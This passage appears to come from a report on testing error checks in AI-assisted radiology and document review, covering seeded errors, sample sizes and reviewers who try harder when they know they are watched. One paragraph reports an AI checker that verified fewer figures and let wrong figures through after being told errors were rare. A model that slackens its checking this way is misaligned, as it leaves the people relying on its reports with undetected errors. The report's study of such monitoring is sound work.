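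The formula assumes independent results, but one careless reviewer may miss many errors. If four reviewers each see 24 errors, and results from the same reviewer have a correlation of 0.05, Emadi's correction for repeated runs raises the number of errors needed from 96 to about 206.

The seeded errors must also enter at the stage where the real errors would occur. To test whether a conclusion check catches perception errors, the hospital could delete a mark from the system's description and have the last stage draw a conclusion from what remains. This works in a modular system, but a single multimodal model may still use the image, so there the hospital would do better to reuse cases in which the model is known to have misread the image.

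Testing a check with obvious errors makes it look more effective than it is. Singh and Pawar changed percentages by 3 to 12 points and dollar amounts by 15% to 40%. The models they tested caught 71% to 98% of the wrong percentages but only 49% to 86% of the wrong dollar amounts, which often still looked plausible. Similarly, a test made up of swapped left and right breasts would be a poor measure of how often radiologists notice a faint mass that the system missed.

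Seeded errors can't show how often the system itself makes mistakes, as *Jev-LiteMAS* points out, because the hospital chose how many to plant. To estimate that rate, the hospital needs a careful independent reading of each case in a random sample of ordinary cases. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below Lijo's break-even point of 0.85%, it would have to check 352 outputs and find no errors.

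Reviewers may look harder when they know they are being tested. In an experiment by Evans and colleagues, radiologists missed fewer of the planted cancers when they knew they were in a study, though cancers were also more common in that session.

Lijo found a related effect in an AI model that checked briefs against company filings. When Lijo told it that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. People may react less strongly, but a test with many errors could also inflate their catch rate.

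A hospital can reduce this distortion by seeding errors rarely, over months, and telling staff that it does so without saying when. At one seeded error per hundred cases, seeding 96 errors would take 9,600 cases. Someone must also keep a list of the seeded errors and remove each one before it affects a patient's care. If staff become more careful because any case might be a test, the measured rate is accurate only while the programme continues.
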